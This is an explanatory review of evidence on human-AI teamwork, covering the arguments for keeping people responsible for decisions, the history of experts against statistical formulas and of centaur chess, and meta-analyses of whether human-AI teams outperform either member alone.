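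Human teams, too, often have unclear or competing goals without realising it, according to Anita Williams Woolley, who studies collective intelligence and is one of Gonzalez's co-authors. She says in a Carnegie Mellon University article that "nothing else really matters until you have that handled". An AI could help by prompting a team to clarify its priorities, though the team would still have to choose them.

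### Answering for the result

The fourth argument is about responsibility. Someone who is refused a loan or harmed by a treatment can ask the official or doctor for reasons, and an employer or court can hold that official or doctor to account. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that an AI "cannot bear responsibility" in this way, however accurate it is, so people should approve any decision with serious consequences.

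Holding people accountable may even make the measured result worse. Gonzalez and colleagues report that people are less willing to accept an AI's recommendation when the stakes are high, partly because they will be accountable for the outcome. If the AI is more accurate than they are, their reluctance makes the team less accurate. Someone who accepts the argument from responsibility may think that loss of accuracy is justified.

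One objection is that responsibility need not fall on a person involved in the decision. Nobody operates a modern lift, but its owner and manufacturer can still be liable for an accident. Clear rules making companies liable for their AI systems would weaken the argument for requiring a person to sign each decision. The signature is also worth little if the person signing has no time to examine the case or no real power to refuse, and that person can then be blamed for a result they had no control over.

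### Dividing reasoning, memory and attention

Gonzalez, Woolley and their colleagues bring the four arguments together in a framework, which appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. It treats a team as a group that has to reason, remember and pay attention, and divides each of these between people and AI:

| Function | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Keep track of stated goals, point out inconsistencies and suggest alternatives | Set goals and limits, weigh values, question the AI's output and approve important decisions |
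| Memory | Store and retrieve past decisions, and record who knows what | Check sources and add practical knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Attention | Monitor large amounts of information and flag what looks urgent | Judge unusual or ambiguous cases and change priorities |

People also design the team, including who has authority and when a case should go to someone more senior. In lending, for example, the AI would score applications, while loan officers would decide borderline cases and explain the decisions to applicants.

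Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI does the routine monitoring, people may stop paying attention and miss the unusual cases that the framework leaves to them.

The framework is a proposal and presents no new data. Gonzalez and colleagues say that much of the existing evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes, and some of their own support is weaker than it appears. They write that clinical teams outperform both people alone and AI alone when clinicians learn to question the AI and the system gives evidence for its answers. For this they cite an experiment on how patients evaluate medical consultations, not on whether a team's diagnoses are correct.

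Some parts of the framework are also likely to last longer than others. Gonzalez and colleagues assign unusual cases to people because AI often struggles with the unexpected, a reason that would disappear if AI came to handle such cases better than people do. They assign responsibility to people for moral reasons, which would still hold if AI became more accurate.

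## The view that the task and the gap in ability decide

People who think the task matters most argue that once a machine is far better at a well-defined task, neither a skilled person nor a good process can add much. The machine makes few mistakes, and a person who tries to correct them will usually do more harm than good. The evidence for this view comes from comparisons between experts and simple formulas, which go back to the 1930s, and from the history of human-machine teams in board games.

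### Experts against formulas

Meehl, who devised the broken-leg example, also collected evidence that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. His 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinical prediction, in which an expert forms a judgement from the facts of a case, with statistical prediction, in which a clerk enters those facts into a formula. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, there were 16 to 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly one chose the studies. The formula did about as well as the expert or better in all but one.

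In one of these studies, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared predictions of first-year marks for 162 students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk used a formula with two inputs, the student's rank at school and an aptitude test score. Counsellors had both of those, plus several more test results, a form the student had filled in, notes from a preliminary interview and an interview of their own. Sarbin measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means predictions bear no relation to the results and 1 means they match perfectly. For men, the correlation was 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the formula. For women, it was 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the formula. The differences between counsellors and formula were not significant, so the extra information and the interviews gave the counsellors no measurable advantage.

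Another study in the book tested something close to a human-AI team. Melton asked 14 counsellors to predict the marks of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable formula, and the other three were not significantly more accurate. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the formula, though the difference was only borderline significant. But the formula helped the weaker counsellors, who predicted as well as the good ones when they could use it. In the 2024 review's terms, those counsellors achieved augmentation without synergy.

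Meehl was cautious about these results. Nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and often little was known about the experts' skill. Some formulas also had an unfair advantage, because researchers had tested them on the same cases used to build them.

A much larger later review, the meta-analysis *Clinical vs. Mechanical Prediction* by William Grove and colleagues (2000), pooled 136 studies and supported the same conclusion. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface to his book that experts were more accurate in no more than 5% of them. The meta-analysis itself found experts substantially better in 6–16% of the studies and formulas substantially better in 33–47%, depending on the method of analysis. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Where cost matters, a tie still favours the formula, because having a clerk apply it is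 much cheaper than having an expert conduct interviews.

### Why a copy of the judge beats the judge

The formulas did not have to be good to beat the judges. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by the American psychologist Robyn Dawes, reviewed studies of a method called bootstrapping. A researcher finds the weights that best reproduce a judge's past predictions, for example how much the judge seems to count exam results against references, and then uses a formula with those weights in place of the judge. The formula contains only the judge's own knowledge, yet it was more accurate than the judge in all five studies below. The figures are average correlations with the true result.

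| Prediction | Judge | Formula copying the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year marks (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| First-year marks (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

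The usual explanation is consistency. A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, while a person may give an exam result more weight on Monday than on Tuesday, or rate an average applicant highly after reading three poor applications. Suppose a judge's predictions consist of a stable policy plus random variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. Then:

judge's correlation = policy's correlation × √(share of the variance in predictions that comes from the policy)

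If the policy alone would have a correlation of 0.50 and half the variance in the judge's predictions is random, the judge's correlation is 0.50 × √0.5, or about 0.35, which is close to what the judges in Illinois achieved. A formula that copies the judge keeps the policy and removes the random variation. It also removes any real insight that the weights don't capture, so it can beat the judge only if the judge's departures from the policy are mostly noise.

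The random weights show how little the judge's policy contributed. Dawes and Corrigan built 10,000 formulas for each study with random weights, fixing only the direction of each factor so that, for instance, better marks always counted in an applicant's favour. On average these did about as well as the formulas that copied judges, and equal weights did better than both. When every factor counts in the right direction, changing the weights makes little difference. For example, if two unrelated factors X and Y are measured on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80.

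Some of the comparisons are weaker than the table suggests. The 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee covers only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. The judges in the two studies of first-year marks were graduate students. But Dawes also had results for professionals. Of 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis, five beat the equal-weights formula and none beat the best-fitting one. In another study, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the time, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right for 80% of the firms.

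Dawes still thought people were necessary, because someone has to choose the factors and often to observe them. In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did predict survival. The doctors' observations were useful even though they could not combine them into an accurate overall rating. Dawes compared their skill in knowing what to look for to that of a chess grandmaster, who considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to look at.

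### How long centaurs last

Chess programs later acquired that skill too. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of a game and learned by playing against itself. Within 24 hours it reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and it beat a leading program in each, including the chess engine Stockfish, which examined about 900 times as many positions. *The Age of the Centaur is Over Skynet Goes Live*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog that Cowen runs with the economist Alex Tabarrok, concluded that people now added "absolutely nothing" to chess teams. That was an inference, since AlphaZero had played another program, not a centaur, and a program can be much stronger than its rivals and still make mistakes that a person could catch.

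A year later the pseudonymous American writer Gwern Branwen made the general argument in a Reddit discussion that avturchin (2018) reposted on the forum LessWrong as *Gwern about centaurs*. Gwern argued that engines had been improving for decades and there was no reason for them to stop, so a partnership that depended on their remaining weaknesses could not last. Gwern estimated that the centaur era in chess "lasted barely a decade" and would have been shorter if research on chess programs had not slowed after Deep Blue. In the repost's headline, avturchin went further than Gwern and gave any useful human-machine combination at most ten years.

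Gwern thought the period in Go was shorter still, "a year at best". In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. It lost the fourth game after badly misjudging a position, so Gwern allowed that a top player might have improved its results by spotting such "delusions". By May 2017, when a stronger version called Master beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, Gwern thought a human partner would only have made the program worse. This is plausible, but Gwern inferred it from the programs' lead over people and cited no results from teams.

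Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018) pointed out that centaurs had rarely replaced an engine's judgement with their own and had mostly decided which engine to believe when several disagreed. A person might therefore be useful again if other programs as strong as AlphaZero appeared and recommended different moves. Different programs did appear, but Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reported that a program had taken over the choice. Researchers had combined up to ten systems, each trained to play differently, in a program that switched between them when one got stuck. The combination beat AlphaZero and was better at chess puzzles designed to defeat ordinary engines.

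In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the chess precedent to programming, saying that software engineering was already in its "centaur phase" and that the phase might be "very brief" (Slashdot, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*). Infobae's *La “fase centauro”* (2026) describes three stages. The AI first does part of the work under human supervision, then does all of it under supervision, and finally needs no supervision. Amodei added that demand for engineers could rise while the phase lasted. More jobs would therefore not show that the partnership was permanent.

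### The features of a task

Whether other work will follow chess and Go depends on how closely it resembles them. Five features matter most:

- Fixed rules: the permitted actions and the goal stay the same throughout the task.
- Fast and clear feedback: the result soon shows whether a decision was good.
- Complete information: everything relevant is available to whoever makes the decision, including the AI.
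- Divisibility: the work splits into parts that different people or machines can do separately.
- Ease of checking: testing an answer takes much less effort than producing it.

Fixed rules and clear feedback let a program practise millions of times without waiting for real-world results. The broken-leg argument doesn't apply when information is complete, because the person has no extra facts to contribute. Chess and Go have all three features, so one would expect machines to overtake people at them sooner than at most other tasks.

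People can benefit when a job divides into separate tasks. Dominic Coey (2026) models a job as two tasks that are both necessary. AI can do task A but not task B, and output is whichever is smaller, min(A, B). Suppose a software company can work out what customers want for 20 features a month but can write only ten, so it delivers ten. If AI lets it write 1,000, it delivers 20, and any further growth depends on the people who understand customers. Better AI has made their work more valuable. This result depends on the assumption that AI cannot do task B. A chess move doesn't divide in this way, since a player has to choose one move and an engine can choose it unaided. Coey dates the centaur period in chess from 2005 to about 2014.

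When answers are easy to check, a person can catch the AI's mistakes today, but developers can also train an AI that makes fewer of them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In *The short age of dragon riders*, the physicist Antoine Tilloy (2026) writes that public models now surpass most theoretical physicists at most technical tasks, such as long calculations, proofs and turning well-posed problems into code. The best researchers are still better at choosing questions and finding a way out of dead ends. Tilloy doubts that this advantage will last, and describes human-AI discovery as a passing phase. The prediction is better supported for calculations than for choosing questions, because no program can quickly check whether a question was worth asking.

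The main objection to the argument from games is that most work lacks their limited options and full information. A LessWrong user called norswap made this point in reply to a comment by Gwern, saying that one cannot easily generalise from such games to everything people do. Gwern answered that in that case Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from chess either, when it seemed to favour centaurs. Gwern's reply is a fair criticism of anyone who cited freestyle chess as a model for the economy and then dismissed chess once engines pulled ahead, but it doesn't show that medicine or management will follow the same course.

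The studies of experts and formulas are better evidence on this point because they come from outside games. A student's marks depend on illness, friendships and luck, and counsellors learn months later whether they were right. Formulas still did well, so incomplete information and slow feedback don't by themselves give people an advantage. But as in games, the goal was set in advance, because researchers had already chosen the outcome to predict. The studies therefore provide little evidence about work in which people must first decide what they are trying to achieve.

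### What the view predicts

If the gap in ability decides, the person's contribution should shrink as the AI improves and eventually become negative. Suppose, for illustration, that a person corrects 30% of an AI's mistakes but also replaces 5% of its correct answers with wrong ones. If the person's habits stay the same while the AI improves, 100 cases turn out as follows:

| AI alone | Mistakes the person corrects | Right answers the person spoils | Team |
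|---|---|---|---|
| 70 right | 9 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| 80 right | 6 | 4 | 82 |
| 90 right | 3 | 4.5 | 88.5 |
| 99 right | 0.3 | 4.95 | 94.35 |

The person starts to lower the team's score below the AI's own once the AI is right about 86% of the time. The person could avoid this by learning to intervene less. With the 99% AI, the person would have to spoil fewer than about one in 330 correct answers to avoid lowering the score. A process that blocked most of the person's interventions would also prevent the loss, but it could add at most 0.3 points to the AI's own score unless the person got better at finding mistakes. The view would be wrong if teams kept a steady lead over AI systems as those systems improved, or if changing only the process produced large gains over an AI that was already far ahead of the person.

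## Did chess teams beat engines, and was process the reason?

Engines improved rapidly after ZackS won in 2005, and people kept entering tournaments with them. Chess records can therefore help show whether a person's contribution shrinks as the machine gets better. They can also help test Kasparov's claim that a team can beat a strong computer and that process is the reason. Testing the first part requires games in which centaurs and engines met or played under similar conditions. The second part is harder to show because teams also differ in their hardware, opening preparation and knowledge of engines.

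Centaurs did better than engines overall in the eight PAL/CSS tournaments from 2005 to 2008. But *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that players debating whether centaurs were really better settled on "yes, but...". The centaurs' lead was clearer in round-robin events, where everyone plays everyone, than in open events, where entrants learned their next opponent at short notice. This suggests that preparation mattered. Hardware also mattered. According to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Zorchamp, the centaur that won the second tournament, ran on Hydra's multiprocessor machine, so we can't tell from its victory how much the people added.

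### Comparing the quality of moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the moves themselves instead of the results. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 update of an earlier study, Regan used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyse 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. About half of the engine performances came from international computer competitions and half from long test matches run by a group called CEGT. Each performance covered at least 100 moves. Regan used three measures of quality:

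- Move-matching: the percentage of moves that were also Stockfish's first choice.
- Raw error: the average amount, in pawns, by which Stockfish scored the chosen move below its own best move.
- Scaled error: the same loss, adjusted so that it counts for less when one side is already ahead.

For example, if Stockfish's best move leaves White 0.50 pawns ahead and White's actual move leaves a lead of 0.30, the raw error is 0.20 pawns. Regan scaled the errors because people make noticeably larger ones in unbalanced positions, and engines do so almost as much. Positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead didn't count.

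On move-matching, freestyle entrants had 8 of the top 10 performances, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have had about half. On both error measures, freestyle entrants had slightly fewer than half of the top places, because the CEGT engines had much lower errors than engines in the other computer events.

Average error is probably a better guide to strength than how often a team's moves match Stockfish's. A different move can be just as good, and a team that plays the move most of its engines recommend may match another engine more often without playing better chess. By average error, the teams were about level with the engines. But the comparison may be a little unfair to the teams, because the CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, longer than any freestyle team had.

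Regan acknowledged other weaknesses. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had, although Regan argued that even a weaker analyser can detect differences in overall quality. The earlier study had used Rybka 3, which could have inflated the scores of the many freestyle teams that had used earlier versions of Rybka. Switching to Stockfish removed most of that problem, and the lead in move-matching remained, even when Regan added engines from the five years after the last PAL/CSS event.

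### The 2014 Freestyle Battle

A later tournament put centaurs and much stronger engines in the same field. In February 2014, 30 invited players began a two-month round-robin on the InfinityChess server, with 90 minutes each per game and 15 seconds added per move. Before each round, they chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. Sixteen always played as centaurs and nine usually did. Three mostly used engines alone, and two always did.

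Nickel, the tournament director, published a count after 18 of the 29 rounds. Centaurs had played engines 96 times, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses, and led by 53.5 points to 42.5. That is a score of 55.7%. Turning the Elo formula round gives the size of the lead in rating points:

rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(0.557 ÷ 0.443) ≈ 40

Some of this lead came from the centaurs playing White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 35 out of 54 with White (64.8%) and 18.5 out of 42 with Black (44.0%). Giving the two colours equal weight reduces the centaurs' score to 54.4%, or a lead of about 31 rating points.

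Chance could explain a lead of that size. The standard error, a measure of how much a score typically varies by luck, is about three percentage points for these games. The corrected lead of 4.4 percentage points is about one and a half standard errors from zero, and even the uncorrected lead is under two. A range of two standard errors either way runs from the centaurs being about 10 rating points weaker than the engines to about 70 points stronger.

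The remaining rounds might have narrowed that range. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists the centaur Intagrand first with a final score of 20.5 out of 29 and Maximus second with 19.5, but doesn't separate games against engines from games against other centaurs. Nickel's count at round 18 appears to be the last one published.

### Hardware, openings and slips

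The centaurs' results depended heavily on which engine they faced:

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, various versions | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Cryptic was a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on some of the most powerful machines in the tournament. Centaurs had no lead over it. This is what one would expect if part of the centaurs' lead came from having better computers than the engines they beat, and Nickel lists using several computers at once among a centaur's advantages. But thirty games are too few to settle the matter, and Cryptic may have differed from the other engines in more than its hardware.

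Openings probably mattered more. The centaurs won 24 games against engines, 20 of them with White, which has more control over the opening. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' lead came mainly from exploiting an advantage out of the opening, and that it almost vanished when they didn't get one. The engines also had opening books that someone had specially prepared. If the person's main contribution is a better book, an engine could use the same book and play alone.

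The runner-up, Alvin Alcala, a Filipino engineer who played as Maximus, found another way to win, by reusing a line that had already beaten his opponent. In *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014), he described a game against Akhtar, an engine entry that had lost to another player in the French Defence, a common opening for Black. Alcala chose the same line, Akhtar followed the earlier game until move 15, and Alcala won with the same strategy. This is a good process, but it works only against an opponent that doesn't learn from a defeat. Akhtar's operator could have removed the weakness by changing its opening book between rounds.

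People could also help by directing the search, as Cramton and Stephen had in 2005. In a game between two centaurs, Erdogan Günes missed a winning queen check because several engines rated it as no better than a draw. In tests afterwards, Houdini took 80 minutes to recommend the check and Stockfish about three. But when someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning continuation in about half a minute. Günes had the tools to do this but trusted the engines' first assessment. His opponent, William Fuller, had noticed the idea in Komodo's analysis during the game.

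Human involvement also had disadvantages, which the centaurs' small lead already reflects. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists five games in which a blunder clearly changed the result. In three of them, somebody entered the wrong move, for example through a mouse slip, and in another an engine malfunctioned. Centaurs also spent time operating their programs, while an engine playing alone could answer instantly from its opening book and calculate throughout its opponent's turn.

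### Skill with engines

If a good process can make up for weak chess skills, a player's own rating should matter less when everyone has an engine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tested this by following the same people across different kinds of tournament. The researchers identified 112 members of the international chess federation who had entered centaur or engine tournaments by 2017, and also collected their conventional games. The main analysis covered 4,929 conventional games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine games. In the engine games, people chose and adjusted the engine beforehand but didn't choose the moves.

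In conventional games, a player rated 183 points higher than another (one standard deviation in this sample) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the player's rating had no measurable effect on the chance of winning and only a tiny effect on the chance of losing. Krakowski and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, and it strongly favoured no meaningful effect. The engine's rating also made no measurable difference, probably because everyone could get a good engine. Draws rose from 39% of conventional games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

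Players' skill with engines did predict success. Krakowski and colleagues gave each player a separate score for this skill, based on earlier results in centaur or engine tournaments. Players who scored one standard deviation higher were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. Players who scored higher on a similar measure were also less likely to lose an engine game, though that result depends on far fewer games. Players' ordinary ratings didn't predict their skill in centaur chess.

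The result held after the researchers allowed for the number of games each person had played, which suggests the score did not simply measure practice. They also counted the different engines each player had used in tournaments, a measure that didn't use past results, and found that players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. Of the 12 tournament winners whose backgrounds the researchers could trace, ten had studied computing or data science. Only six had an official chess rating, averaging 1,994.

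This supports Kasparov's view that strong chess players had no great advantage in centaur chess. It is weaker evidence that process was the reason. A score based on past results shows that some people kept winning, but not what they did to win. The researchers accounted for the engine's rating and type, but not for hardware or opening books. Someone with a fast computer and an excellent opening book would use both again at the next tournament, and so appear skilled. Krakowski and colleagues looked for how people add value in engine tournaments but couldn't find an explanation, perhaps because players keep their settings secret. The winners' advantage could have come from a personal feel for engines, like Stephen's, as much as from a process.

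Selection could also explain part of the result. In the 2005 freestyle event, only untitled players had to qualify. A 1,500-rated player who reached the main event had therefore shown unusual skill with engines, while a grandmaster there might have had very little. Among main-event players, higher ratings would tend to go with weaker computer skills, which could hide a real benefit of being good at chess.

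Krakowski and colleagues checked for one kind of selection. In 2005, players in centaur tournaments had an average rating of 2,462, close to the 2,487 in conventional tournaments. The main findings also held for 2005–2008, before strong players moved away from centaur chess. But similar average ratings don't rule out the effect of a qualifier, because they don't measure how good the strong and weak entrants were with computers. The study also compares teams only with one another, so it can't establish synergy.

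### Changing only the process

A simulation can avoid these problems by keeping the team's members the same and changing only how they make decisions. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired two chess programs. Maia, which learned from human games to play like a person, stood in for a human rated about 1900. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, was the machine. Neither searched ahead. The team played any move they agreed on, and when they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their two moves.

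In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were almost equally strong. Each version of the team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

| Player or team | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Team with an expert chess engine as manager | 0.48–0.50 |
| Team with a trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team with a near-oracle as manager | 0.80 |

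Choosing at random gave a score between those of Maia and Leela, so just combining two different players didn't help. The expert manager scored both moves and picked the one it rated higher. Making it search much more deeply barely improved the team. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because the expert judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it could choose a move that only a much stronger player would know how to follow up.

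The trained manager received the position but not the two suggested moves. It learned from the results of practice games when to rely on Maia and when to rely on Leela. The gain over Maia alone, from 0.40 to 0.54, equals about 100 rating points. Since the two players stayed the same, the change in process must have caused the gain. This is the clearest evidence that process can produce synergy in chess, although the players were programs and the manager had trained for this pair and opponent.

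The expert manager is a less convincing example of teamwork. At its deepest search, it would have scored about 0.94 against the same opponent by choosing its own moves, so anyone who had it would do far better to use it without Maia and Leela. The near-oracle's score isn't a realistic target, because it tested each move against an exact model of the opponent before choosing one. Its score shows that much better choices were available, but it doesn't show that a real team could find them.

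Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, also strengthening the opponent so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. Both managers still achieved synergy when the gap between Leela and Maia was smallest, but neither did at the two larger gaps. The near-oracle still did much better than Leela alone, so Maia's moves could still improve the team's play, but only in a small number of important positions. As the gap grew, those positions became too hard for the managers to identify.

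The trained manager also appears to have learned some chess. It attended more to pieces under attack, though nobody had taught it how pieces move. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that someone who knew no chess would probably fail as a centaur. Krakowski's results are consistent with this, since even the less skilled players in that study knew the game well. A centaur may need some expertise without having to be the strongest player.

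### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess gives people far more time to contribute, since they have days or weeks for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the ICCF's 32nd world championship, describes how the game changed.

Edwards used to win by out-researching opponents. In one game, a respected opening book recommended castling on move 21, and engines of the time also chose it because it kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that castling led to a drawn endgame despite the pawn, and he instead played a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to find. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new 12th move that appeared to lose a piece on a shallow search. He had prepared the move before the game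 and confirmed it with a computer.

Edwards thinks that engines with neural networks, which learn how to assess positions instead of relying on hand-written rules, have since removed most such chances. He sees slow manoeuvring towards a goal beyond the engine's horizon as the main hope left. He tried this in the world final against the Russian player Sergey Osipov. It took 37 moves to make Osipov advance one pawn to the square Edwards wanted. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which is grounds for a draw under the rules. Edwards had to change plans, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

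He won the title with two wins and 14 draws, but neither win came from a plan like this. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one opponent seems to have entered the wrong move by mistake, and the other appears to have forfeited nearly all of his games. Apart from those cases, the other 120 games of the final had only one ordinary win, by Osipov against Thomas Schwetlick.

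Wins have not become common again since then. About 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are drawn, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025). In November 2025 a strong tournament began testing a scoring system that gives a player more credit for a draw with extra material. Tani told the ICCF in August, in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), that 54% of the games in the 34th world final had finished and all of them were draws.

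If 98% of games are draws, even a player who wins all the others scores only 51%, a lead of about seven rating points. The results therefore barely distinguish one good centaur from another. The draws also don't show whether a centaur is better than an engine alone, because every player in these tournaments can use an engine. People may add nothing, or they may all prevent the same occasional mistakes that an unattended engine would make.

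### No mixed tournament after 2014

When Nickel wrote about the Freestyle Battle, the organisers were considering another freestyle tournament for that June and even a world championship. The server's later prize events were for engines instead. *2nd InfinityChess Engine Masters on 27th July* (Nickel and Lutz) describes one in 2014, and *Final Report on Infinity Chess Team Cup 2015* (Steamhammer, 2015) gives the results of a much larger one, with €24,000 in prizes. Krakowski's records continue to 2017, but they list centaur and engine tournaments as separate competitions. There seems to be no record of centaurs and unaided engines competing against each other after the Freestyle Battle.

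By the time engines such as AlphaZero appeared, there was no such competition for comparing them with centaurs. People inferred from the new engines' strength that centaurs had lost their advantage, but apparently nobody tested this. The inference is reasonable, especially since, as Marginal Revolution noted in 2024, programs can now do the centaur's old job of choosing between engines. A fair test would give both sides the same engine, hardware and opening book, and let a person intervene on only one side. If nine games in ten were drawn, detecting an advantage of ten rating points would take roughly 500 games.

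## What pooled experiments show on average

Many experiments have tested human-AI teams on tasks other than chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have pooled them twice, by hand in 2024 and with AI agents in 2026. Both times, the average team did better than the person working alone, but worse than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met their conditions. The 106 experiments in those papers yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several versions of the AI's help or measured performance in several ways. Results from the same experiment tend to be similar, so the researchers used a model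 that accounts for this instead of counting each result as independent evidence.

Average augmentation was g = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of averages that fit the data) from 0.53 to 0.74. Average synergy was g = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Leaving out one experiment or paper at a time gave synergy estimates between −0.28 and −0.19, so no single one accounts for the negative average.

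Despite this loss, teams scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone on average, though the interval just includes zero (−0.03 to 0.62). MIT's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, doesn't reflect this average when it says that teams "didn't surpass" AI systems operating on their own. Replacing every team in the sample with its AI would not have improved results on average. To gain, an organisation would have had to know for each task whether the person or the AI was better.

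The results varied with who was better alone and with the kind of task:

| Results included | Number | Synergy (g) | Augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

When the AI was better alone, teams finished 0.74 above the person and 0.54 below the AI. In other words, they closed a little over half of the gap between the two. When the person was better, teams did better than both members, even though the help came from the weaker one. (Synergy and augmentation are the same comparison in that row. The two figures differ because of how the model estimates them, and when the researchers analysed those 121 results separately, both came to 0.39.)

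The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, as its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks often combine a part that needs human insight with routine work that an AI can do as well or better. For example, an illustrator might come up with the idea for a picture and leave the details to the AI.

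Several heavily studied features made no significant difference to synergy. It averaged −0.25 when the AI explained its answers and −0.21 when it didn't. Showing people how confident the AI was did not reliably help either. Experts and non-experts both averaged −0.23, so expertise by itself did not predict synergy. Synergy depended instead on whether the people in an experiment were better than the particular AI they worked with.

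Vaccaro and colleagues originally called augmentation "weak synergy". According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee objected that a stronger AI helping a weaker person is no more a synergy than the help people get from Google or Photoshop. The researchers agreed and changed the name.

### A meta-analysis run by AI agents

The 2024 review mostly covers AI that classifies or predicts. *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers generative AI, and AI agents did most of the work, following rules the researchers had registered in advance.

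The search began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. For each paper that qualified, an agent looked up every work the paper cited and every work that cited it. Papers found this way became starting points for the next round, and by late October the collection had grown to 15,495 records. One agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants. The system repeats this process on a schedule, so the estimates change as new experiments appear.

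The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each of three stages: screening, full-text review and extraction. They call this a sanity check because it was small and they were not independent. An agent built on a model from a different company also re-examined 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, with the full-text mismatches occurring because it couldn't open the papers. At the extraction stage, it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is encouraging but still compatible with errors in almost one paper in ten. The two models may also make the same mistakes, and checking extracted numbers can't reveal studies that the search missed.

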